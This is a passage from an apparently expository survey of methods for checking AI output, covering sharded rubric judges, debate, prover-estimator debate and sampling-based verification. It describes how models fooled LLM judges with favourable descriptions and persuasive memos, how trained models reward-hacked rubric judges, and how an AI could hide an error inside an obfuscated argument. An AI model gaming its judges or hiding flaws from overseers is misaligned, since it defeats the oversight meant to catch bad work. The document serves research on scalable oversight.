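Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Expert rubrics can be long. *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 professional tasks, mostly uses 15 to 40 criteria per task. PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research, uses 100 to 2,000 per submission. Developers often have a model judge return all the verdicts in one call, so it has to make many decisions at once. The preprint *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) tested whether dividing the criteria among several calls to the same model works better.

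### Separating the number of verdicts from the budget

Several calls use more computing than one, so they might do better for that reason alone. To separate this effect from the effect of splitting the rubric, the researchers defined four arrangements. Let K be the number of criteria in the rubric, S the number of calls, and B the normal budget for one call.

| Arrangement | Calls | Criteria per call | Budget per call | Total budget |
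|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | K | B | B |
| Single judge, full budget | 1 | K | S × B | S × B |
| Pooled judges | S | K | B | S × B |
| Divided judges | S | K/S | B | S × B |

Each divided judge sees the whole submission but grades only part of the rubric. With 40 criteria and ten calls, each one grades four criteria. The full-budget judge has the same budget per criterion but grades all 40, so if the divided judges do better, the cause should be that they give fewer verdicts per call. The main grading results leave out the pooled judges.

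The researchers compared the verdicts with experts' grades using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a judge and an expert each pass 70% of the criteria, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. For the tests with an adversary, the researchers also measured the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unmet criteria, as marked by experts, that the judge accepted.

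### Where division helped

In the main test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 graded samples of the criteria for one PaperBench submission. When the criteria were split among several judges, each judge graded one. The table shows kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

| Criteria to grade | Divided judges | Single judge, full budget | Lead of divided judges over full budget | Single judge |
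|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.04 | 0.631 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.691 | 0.04 | 0.671 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.12 | 0.569 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.632 | 0.11 | 0.599 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.598 | 0.19 | 0.604 |

The divided judges' lead over the full-budget judge grew from 0.04 with 8 criteria to 0.19 with 116. But the ordinary single judge was already well behind with 8 criteria and did only slightly worse with 116, so the added criteria do not explain the whole gap.

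The budgets were also less equal than the design suggests. Each divided judge could write up to 1,500 tokens about its one criterion, for a combined limit of 174,000 tokens across 116 criteria. The full-budget judge could write at most 8,000. The difference may not matter much, since a yes-or-no verdict takes few tokens, but it weakens the claim that the two setups had equal resources.

There is better evidence for splitting the rubric into larger groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, graded the same submission in groups of up to 32 criteria. This takes four calls, whose combined limit would be 6,000 tokens at the study's usual setting. Kappa was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for a single judge and 0.73 for one criterion per call. The larger groups also needed about one twenty-third as many input tokens as one criterion per call, because every call has to include the submission again.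 The exact ranking is uncertain, since the same single judge scored as low as 0.55 on this submission in another test, but the result gives no reason to use a separate call for each criterion.

Asking one judge to work more systematically was enough only for short lists of criteria. The judge filled in a table with a supporting quote and a verdict for each criterion. On legal work, this matched splitting the criteria among several judges (0.614 against 0.611). On the PaperBench submission, Opus 4.8 with the table was only 0.02 behind splitting at 16 criteria but 0.17 behind at 116, where it did worse than without the table.

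Splitting the rubric could also make up for a less capable model. The next table shows results for three Claude models, from weakest to strongest, on the same PaperBench submission.

| Model | Single judge | Single judge, full budget | Divided judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Splitting the rubric among several Sonnet judges worked better than using a single Opus judge and as well as using a single Opus judge with the full budget. But Haiku judges that split the rubric still did far worse than a single Sonnet judge, so splitting could only partly make up for using a weaker model.

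Splitting the rubric helped less on legal work. Akinwande and colleagues used 13 tasks from JudgmentBench, which contains legal documents that lawyers graded against professional rubrics. They gave the judges the full contracts, with a median length of 34,000 tokens. A single Opus 4.8 judge's kappa fell from 0.672 with four criteria per call to 0.538 with 20. With all the criteria for each task, it scored 0.612, or 0.628 with the full budget, while divided judges with four criteria each scored 0.655. The divided judges' lead over the full-budget judge had a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.052. For Haiku and Sonnet, the corresponding intervals included zero.

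### Where it did not help

In the clinical test, the effect of splitting the questions depended on the judge's ability. ROBoto2 contains experts' answers to 22 standard questions about the risk of bias in a medical trial. Haiku's agreement with the experts (kappa) rose from 0.340 with all the questions in one call to 0.416 with one question per call, and giving the single judge a larger budget made no difference. Splitting the questions didn't help Sonnet at any group size, and it lowered Opus 4.8's kappa by 0.053 in one comparison with a full-budget judge.

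Splitting the items among several judges also did not help when a judge could check each item by reading it directly. In one test, Opus 4.8 looked for faulty patches in software projects, with up to 64 independent patches in the same call. A single judge got better at telling faulty patches from correct ones as the number of patches rose, and splitting the patches among judges made the results slightly worse. With 30 biographical facts per biography from FActScore, splitting the facts among Sonnet judges made almost no difference (0.638, against 0.634 for the full-budget judge). Long answers broken into simple claims may therefore not need many separate judges.

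Sometimes a single judge only needs a larger token budget and an instruction to work through each item. When Haiku had to find errors in 64 multiplications, these changes raised a single judge's kappa from 0.51 to 1.00. Splitting the multiplications among several judges reached 0.97, but it was unnecessary because one larger call was enough.

On a second PaperBench submission, with 174 criteria, splitting the rubric raised Sonnet's kappa from 0.046 to 0.165. This was a clear improvement, but the verdicts were still little better than chance.

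### A model of the judge's capacity

Akinwande and colleagues explain these differences with a simple model. Suppose that one call has a budget of b and has to judge n criteria. The chance that it catches a failure on criterion k is

P(catch) = ρₖ · g(b/n) · h(n)

- ρₖ, the *recoverability*, is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure at all.
- g rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the budget per criterion grows.
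- h stays near 1 while the number of criteria is within the judge's capacity, then falls.

Suppose recoverability is 0.9, the budget is ample (g = 1), and h is 1 for four criteria but 0.5 for 40. One judge with all 40 criteria catches 45% of the failures, and a larger budget can't help because g is already at its maximum. Ten judges with four criteria each catch 90%. If recoverability is only 0.2, splitting the rubric raises the rate from 10% to 20%, so most failures are still missed. The model also explains why stronger judges benefit less from splitting, because they can handle more criteria before h falls.

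To test the model, the researchers varied the number of multiplications and the token budget for each one. With 64 tokens per multiplication, Haiku's kappa fell from 0.819 for 8 multiplications to 0.634 for 16 and 0.488 for 32. With 8 multiplications, raising the budget from 16 to 128 tokens each increased kappa from 0.645 to 0.839. A formula that multiplies one factor for the number of multiplications by another for the token budget accounted for 91% of the variation among 12 such results. Such a fit has six adjustable numbers for only 12 results, so the 91% is weaker support for the model than it sounds. The test also involved only one language model doing arithmetic, which is very different from judging a contract.

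The researchers suggest that an overloaded judge checks some criteria against the evidence and decides the rest from surface cues. When asked which criteria it had checked, Sonnet reported only 16% and 27% of them on two PaperBench submissions, and it wrongly rejected 74% and 88% of the criteria that the work met. But on the submission used in the main test, where splitting the rubric had also helped, Sonnet reported checking every criterion. Either these reports were unreliable or overload also affects judges in ways other than making them skip criteria.

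### Work presented to win approval

If a judge relies on surface cues, a proposer can gain approval by describing its work more favourably without improving it. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on four PaperBench submissions, without changing the submissions themselves. Opus 4.8 wrote the favourable descriptions and also acted as the judge. The table shows false acceptance rates.

| Submission | Single judge, ordinary description | Single judge, most favourable description | Divided judges, most favourable description |
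|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0% | 30.3% | 4.2% |
| B | 15.2% | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| C | 16.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| D | 3.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

On average, the favourable descriptions added about 15 percentage points to the single judge's false acceptance rate, and splitting the rubric removed about nine of those points. Most of that average reduction came from Submission A. On Submission B, where the judges also agreed poorly with the experts, splitting the rubric removed less than a fifth of the increase.

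Splitting the rubric ensures that a judge looks at each criterion, but the judge may still believe a one-sided argument about it. The researchers tested this on the legal tasks with memos arguing that the work met every criterion. The single Opus 4.8 judge accepted 50.5% of the unmet criteria with the memos, up from 33.0% without them. The divided judges accepted 40.2%, up from 25.6%.

They then added an opposing advocate, a separate model call that argues that each criterion is unmet. A judge compares the two arguments with the evidence before giving a verdict, as in a limited form of debate. This reduced false acceptance to 16.3%, but false rejection rose from 5.7% to 26.2%. Kappa was slightly lower than with division alone (0.551 against 0.574). The opposing advocate is therefore worthwhile only if accepting bad work is much worse than rejecting good work.

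The researchers chose these memos because they had succeeded against the single judge, which may have made the other arrangements look stronger. In a harder test, the adversary revised its memo over five rounds in response to verdicts from the arrangement of judges it was trying to persuade.

| Opus 4.8 judges | Unmet criteria accepted in the first round | In the last round | In at least one round | False rejection, last round |
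|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 42% | 27% | 52% | 12% |
| Divided judges | 37% | 20% | 55% | 14% |
| Divided judges with an opposing advocate | 24% | 24% | 39% | 28% |

Dividing the rubric alone gave no protection by the cumulative measure. That measure is an upper bound, though, because it combines successes from different rounds and no single memo achieved them all. By the last round, memos were less successful against the divided judges than against those with an opposing advocate. But a real adversary could submit an earlier, more successful memo, so the first-round figures also matter, and they favour the advocate. With Sonnet as both judge and adversary, the cumulative success rates were 96% against the single judge, 96% against the divided judges and 56% with the advocate.

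These results come from 12 documents for each Opus arrangement and 18 for each Sonnet arrangement, and all the judges were Claude models. When nobody was trying to persuade the judges, adding an opposing advocate made the grading worse. On the main PaperBench submission, it reduced the divided Sonnet judges' kappa from 0.738 to 0.601. A validator therefore shouldn't include an opposing advocate by default.

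### Splitting the criteria themselves

A rubric can be divided further by splitting each criterion into smaller questions. Akinwande and colleagues had a model break a criterion into two to four sub-checks, judge each against the evidence, and combine the answers without rereading the submission. The table shows how this changed kappa compared with ordinary division of the rubric.

| Work graded | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
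|---|---|---|---|
| Main PaperBench submission | −0.043 | +0.118 | +0.001 |
| Legal documents | not reported | −0.097 | −0.152 |
| Clinical trials | −0.103 | −0.174 | not reported |

The large gain for Sonnet did not carry over to other work. Splitting criteria reduced agreement in seven of the 11 combinations of dataset and judge, made almost no difference in one and improved it in three. Splitting seems to help only when a criterion really is a list of things that someone can verify separately.

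Many criteria can't be fully checked in separate parts. Suppose a rubric asks whether a memo correctly advises a client on ending a contract. Sub-checks might confirm that the memo cites the termination clause, gives a notice period and reaches a conclusion. All three could pass even if the memo applies the notice period to the wrong clause, a problem like the mismatched units in the fuel program. On the clinical questions, splitting also made judges less likely to answer that the trial report gave no information, though this was sometimes the experts' answer. The share of such answers fell from 29% to 18% for Haiku and from 19% to 14% for Sonnet.

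Dividing a rubric avoids this problem because each judge still gets complete criteria and the whole submission. The number of criteria to give each judge at a time has to be found by testing. Sonnet did better on PaperBench with 32 criteria at a time than with one, while Haiku did best on the clinical questions with one at a time.

### Combining judges who each assess the whole answer

Instead of making each judge's work smaller, a validator can combine more judges of the whole answer. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, did this with Weaver, a system that uses 33 reward models and language model judges. Each one scores every candidate answer, and Weaver turns the scores into accept-or-reject votes. It discards the least useful voters and weights the rest by their estimated reliability:

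odds that an answer is right = prior odds × Πᵢ P(voteᵢ | right) / P(voteᵢ | wrong)

Suppose an answer is initially as likely to be right as wrong. Judge A accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so a vote to accept multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4.5. Judge B accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so a vote to reject multiplies those odds by 0.8. If A accepts the answer and B rejects it, the odds are 3.6 to 1, or a probability of about 78%, whereas an unweighted vote would be a tie.

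Weaver estimates these acceptance rates mostly from how often the judges agree. Let π be the share of answers that are right. If judge i accepts a share aᵢ of right answers and fᵢ of wrong ones, the chance that judges i and j both accept an answer is

πaᵢaⱼ + (1 − π)fᵢfⱼ

Weaver estimates π from a labelled sample of 1% of the data and then finds the rates that best fit the agreement between all pairs of judges. The formula assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent once we know whether the answer is right. If several judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement can make them look reliable. APEL's method of weighting students by their agreement had the same weakness.

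Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The table shows the share of questions for which the chosen answer was right.

| Method | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Average of four question sets |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten top-ranked reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
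| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

In *Weaver*, a shorter account of the project, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that individual judges were right 43% to 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. The judges' collective verdict was right 91% of the time when at least 20 agreed and 48% of the time when they were evenly split.

Adding more judges to Weaver brought smaller and smaller gains, which its developers attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver's 33 judges came from different models, and extra opinions from the same model may help even less. When Akinwande and colleagues repeated the grading by Sonnet judges that split the rubric and took a majority vote, kappa rose by only 0.011. Weaver's questions have a single final answer, and it gives a probability that the whole answer is right, but it can't show which requirement a long report failed to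 meet. Its developers left the model that wrote the answers unchanged, so the results show how well Weaver selects answers, not how it would work as a training reward.

### Training on rubric scores

Developers use rubric scores as rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes these rewards as a complement to automatic checks such as unit tests and as a way to train models on tasks that have no such check.

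Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best method gave the judge the rubric but asked for one overall score. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on overall scores without a rubric. Asking for one score also worked better than judging each criterion separately and adding up the weights. This result doesn't contradict the case for splitting a long rubric, because these rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria and the researchers had chosen the weights by hand.

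GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what that judge overlooks. The relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA Diamond is more reliable because those questions have known answers.

The quality of the rubric mattered too. In a separate test, the trained model scored 35.9% on HealthBench when another model wrote the rubrics with access to a reference answer, and 32.0% when that model wrote them without one. With rubrics written by physicians, it scored 34.8%. So this method works best when someone already knows a good answer, but a validator of expert-level work may not have one.

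Two later experiments show the effects of longer training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then had three leading models check the criteria that the trained model had newly received credit for meeting. The table shows the weighted share that all three rejected.

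| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria when it graded the original model's medical answers. The two rates have different denominators, but the difference is consistent with the effect of optimisation pressure described earlier.

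The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The first group suggests that rubric writers should avoid joining requirements with "and", as *Xpertbench* already requires. This differs from having a model split every criterion automatically, because an expert can decide which requirements are truly separate.

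Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another small model in *Rubric Dropout*. On medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. To counter this, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same easy criteria every time. Near-duplicate criteria can defeat this method, because if three criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. It therefore helps to drop near-duplicates together.

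Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Both scores were still below the ordinary method's earlier peaks of 31.2% and 67.5%. Stopping training at those peaks would have worked better, but finding them required a judge that cost about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In their experiments, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of when the three checking models' score peaked.

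Yang and colleagues used a training judge that graded all the criteria in one call, so having to make many decisions at once may have caused some of its mistakes. They did not test splitting the criteria among several judges. Splitting would probably do less to prevent a judge from giving credit to an answer that meets half of a criterion or makes a related but different point, since a judge can make those mistakes while grading a single criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that deliberately adds biases to judges to study their effects, also lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the ways to exploit judges.

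Even accurate verdicts can't make up for a requirement that the rubric leaves out. After training a model with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had leading models compare its answers from before and after. Those using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those judging without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training begins. Someone still has to notice the missing requirements, because a judge that checks only the listed criteria isn't asked to look for them.

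## Questions broken into smaller questions, and debate

In *recursive decomposition*, a person or model splits a hard question into sub-questions and keeps splitting them until each one is easy enough for a weak validator to answer. The answers then combine, level by level, into an answer to the original question.

Suppose the question is whether a company has broken any environmental law, and the evidence is several hundred pages of its records. The sub-questions might cover individual laws, then the conditions each law sets, then particular events. One of the smallest questions might be whether a delivery took place before a permit expired, which anyone can answer by comparing two dates.

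Such trees grow quickly. If every question splits into three sub-questions, ten levels of splitting produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom, called leaves. At one minute per leaf, a person would need about 984 hours to check them all.

### From amplification to step-by-step checking

In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*. A person answers a hard question by putting sub-questions to several copies of a model and combining the replies. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model, so the person can take on harder questions each time. The researchers tried this on simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a short program instead of a person to split the questions. The model learned to solve the problems without being given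 answers to the full problems.

Ought, a research non-profit, used the name *factored cognition* for the idea that people could solve hard problems through many small contributions, each by someone who sees only part of the problem. In its later method, iterated decomposition, researchers looked through a record of a model's sub-answers, found the failing step, and split or rewrote it. Ought reported in 2023 that this raised models' accuracy in describing the placebo in a medical trial from 25% to 65%.

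In 2021, OpenAI used recursive decomposition to summarise whole books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries until one summary covered the book. People could judge each summary against the short text it was based on, without reading the rest of the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books, and many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

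In 2023, OpenAI researchers had people mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as right or wrong. A reward model trained on these marks picked a correct solution to 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on whether the final answers were right. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps when training its reasoning model R1, without success. It reported in 2025 that steps were hard to define and that the model learned to exploit the reward.

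### Following one branch of the tree

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to avoid checking the whole tree. One model gives an answer and another disputes it. If the answer is wrong, either one of its sub-answers is wrong or the sub-answers do not support it. The opponent points to that fault, the two models argue only about it, and they repeat the process one level down. In the example tree, they reach a single leaf after ten steps, and the validator judges only that leaf. No human needs to check the other 59,048 leaves, provided the opponent would have objected to a fault in any of them.

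*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The model defends the function by tracing its steps, and the opponent disputes only the step that calls a shared library. The model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change. In the rubric experiments, the opposing advocate also argued against the work, but the judges still had to rule on every criterion.

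Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time decide any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

"AI safety via debate" reports a simple experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing pixels in turn to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge, a small image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters.

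Later tests used language models as debaters. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a QuALITY story and the judges could not. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without it, and model judges reached 76% and 48%. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. In these tests, the debaters exchanged a few short arguments about a whole answer rather than working down a tree of smaller questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether debating one branch can replace checking all of them.

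### When neither debater can find the faulty step

A debate can expose the fault only if the opponent knows which branch to follow. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments that both debaters know are wrong, though neither can find the faulty step. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose unintentionally in earlier debate experiments.

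The standard example concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. Suppose a model claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. The model splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into three ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a divisor. No efficient method of finding one is known, and a common form of encryption relies on this. If the ranges are split in the same way for ten levels and the opponent guesses at each level, it will choose the false claim every time in only one of 59,049 debates.

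In this example, the validator could run the fast test too. Most questions have no such test, so the validator would have to decide whether to accept an argument when an opponent can't point to a fault in it. Accepting it would reward models for making their errors hard to find, but rejecting it would mean rejecting correct arguments too, since they have no faults to point to.

### Writing out the whole argument

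One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require that the model be able to write out its full reasoning in steps that a person could check. In outline, the opponent then names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step using the earlier steps it depends on. An opponent that works through the whole text will find any false step, so the model cannot hide an error behind a sub-claim that is too hard to examine.

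The theorem covers any computation of at most polynomial length, meaning its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Under the paper's assumptions, the honest model can win with little more computation than it needs to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. For a long contract, a person would need to see only a small, fixed number of sentences.

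Another version allows judgements to vary at random. The honest model then wins more than half the time, and repeating the debate makes the right outcome more likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the main theorem for this version with Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs. The check confirms the mathematics but does not test how language models or people behave.

The theorem also defines correctness by human judgement, so if people consistently misread a certain kind of clause, an honest debate will reproduce their mistake.

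The researchers propose using human judgements only during training. After training, the two models would still debate, and the user would trust the answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw, so the opponent would have to remain reliable on questions that no person checks.

The main drawback is the length of the argument. In the example tree, the model would have to write out all 59,049 leaves, and its opponent would have to read them. For a large change to a program, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This approach reduces the human work to almost nothing, but it gives up debate's other advantage, that the models expand only the branch they disagree about.

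### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, from the 2025 paper, keeps the tree but gives the opponent an easier job. A *prover* makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims. An *estimator* does not have to find the false one and only says how likely each is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
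2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for all the sub-claims together. The procedure works out what they imply for the claim above and rewards the prover if the estimator's figures disagree in the direction the prover predicted.
4. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the two models repeat the process for it.
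5. At the bottom, the procedure compares the estimator's last probability with a human judgement.

Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 60%. A prover that had called the 90% too high gains an average of 0.3 times that round's weight, and one that had called it too low loses the same amount. The weights rise each round, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's figures finally have to match human judgement.

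In the example of the large number, suppose the prover splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges and claims of each that it contains no divisor. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a divisor, but not which one. It can therefore say that the number is certainly not prime and still give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so whichever claim it picks will be true 99% of the time. On average it gains nothing by calling the estimate too high or too low, so hiding the error no longer helps it.

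### Arguments that depend on every part

An estimator could also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument. If a claim needs 100 sub-claims to be true, a little doubt about each is enough to sink the whole. The theorem therefore applies to correct arguments only if they are *stable*. Let ε be the largest chance that any single sub-answer is wrong. A claim has stability ρ if

P(the answer to the claim changes) ≤ ρ · ε

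for every value of ε and however the mistakes are related to one another. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. In an example from the paper, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. With 300 studies, 200 are positive, and 50 of those would have to be wrong to wipe out the majority. If a random 50 always were, each positive study would be wrong a quarter of the time and the majority would always disappear, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all of its 300 steps, ρ is 300.

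Stability also determines how many debates it takes to get a useful training signal. The number is roughly ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. The table applies this formula to the example tree, assuming all the sub-claims are true.

| What a claim needs | ρ | Debates needed, roughly (ρ¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| All three sub-claims | 3 | 59,049 |
| Any two of the three | 1.5 | 58 |
| Any one of the three | 1 | 1 |

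When a claim depends on every one of its sub-claims, prover-estimator debate does no better by this measure than an opponent that guesses. It helps when enough evidence overlaps that no single piece decides the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using it for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and using formal proof software for mathematical claims.

They prove two main results. If the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim in a stable argument, then by being honest it earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover strategy, honest or not, there is also an estimator that keeps the average reward to at most

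(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Together these mean that a prover trained to maximise its reward should answer almost all questions correctly, if training finds the best strategies. The limit on dishonest provers doesn't require stability. An unstable argument therefore leads to rejection, even if it is correct, so the method errs towards false rejection.

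The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but its upper limit on that effort can be very large. The limit grows in proportion to q · 2³ᑫ · n · d² / η², where q is the number of sub-claims per claim, n is the length of the question in bits and d is the number of levels. The factor 2³ᑫ alone rises from 512 for three sub-claims to about a billion for ten. To be useful, η must be less than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With three sub-claims, ten levels and ρ = 1.5, the formula gives more than a billion calls to the prover for every bit of the question. The formula omits a constant and the actual number of calls could be much lower, so this figure is not a forecast, but it also doesn't show that the method is practical.

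The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The original 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three later co-authors found and corrected the error, and the definition above comes from the version dated July 2026.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the method, she wrote that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The stability condition partly supports her view, because it excludes arguments that depend on every step, where a single hidden error does the most damage.

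Even a full solution would be only part of a case for trusting a model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour.

### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a QuALITY question was correct. Both roles started from the same Llama model with one billion parameters. Larger commercial models stood in for human judgement and decided whether the final sub-claims were true.

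Training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover still behaved much like the untrained model, since a measure of the difference between the two hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

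Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, and they argue that small scale was not the only cause. The experiment does not establish their explanation, because a prover that can't split a claim sensibly doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, and one that barely changes during training has not learned to follow any incentive.

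The rewards also differed from those in the theorem. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on sub-claims, whereas in the original game it gains exactly what the prover loses. They acknowledge that they used shallow trees and did not test hidden errors. The experiment therefore shows that the method is hard to get working with small models, but it does not show whether the method prevents obfuscation once it works.

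### Checking one model by sampling its answers

Debate needs a second model that is about as capable as the first, and one of the two has to argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and propose checking a single model. They build on *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover by asking it questions, some of them chosen at random. Classic results show that a verifier can check very long computations this way.

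But those results apply to computations with exact mathematical definitions, and they can fail when a step depends on something like human judgement, whose inner workings the verifier cannot see. Earlier researchers proved that no such method can work for every computation that includes such steps. If the result depends on every human judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *robust*. It is ε-robust if the result stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the human judgements change. One of their protocols works as follows:

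1. The model carries out the whole computation and records every question for human judgement, together with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code calculated from the record, which makes any later change detectable.
3. It uses cryptography to prove that a record matching the code leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random and compares the answers with real human judgements.

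If the example tree were 5%-robust, a false result would need more than 2,952 wrong answers among the 59,049 leaves. Forty random checks would miss all of them about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), and 120 checks would miss them about 0.2% of the time. Nobody has to find where the argument fails, so hiding the flaw does not help the model.

It is less clear whether real tasks are robust. If a single illegal delivery means a company has broken the law, one leaf can change the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but not with correlated errors, and it does little to stop a model that can choose which answers to falsify. If eleven people answered each of the 59,049 questions, the record would contain 649,539 answers, but changing six of them could still reverse the result.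 The protocol would then need about 260,000 random checks, more than four times the number of leaves. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a guarantee of robustness.

The paper also gives a protocol for computations that are not robust, which applies when a polynomial of fairly low degree can describe the answers the computation relies on. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so comparing the model's version with the real one at a single random point will almost certainly expose a false answer. A standard method can put a database into this form, but there is no evidence that human judgement can be described this way.

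These results are all theorems, and the paper lists experiments as future work. The two protocols described here use cryptography and hold only against a cheating model with limited computing power, though some of the paper's other protocols hold even if that power is unlimited.

### Returning the model to a saved state

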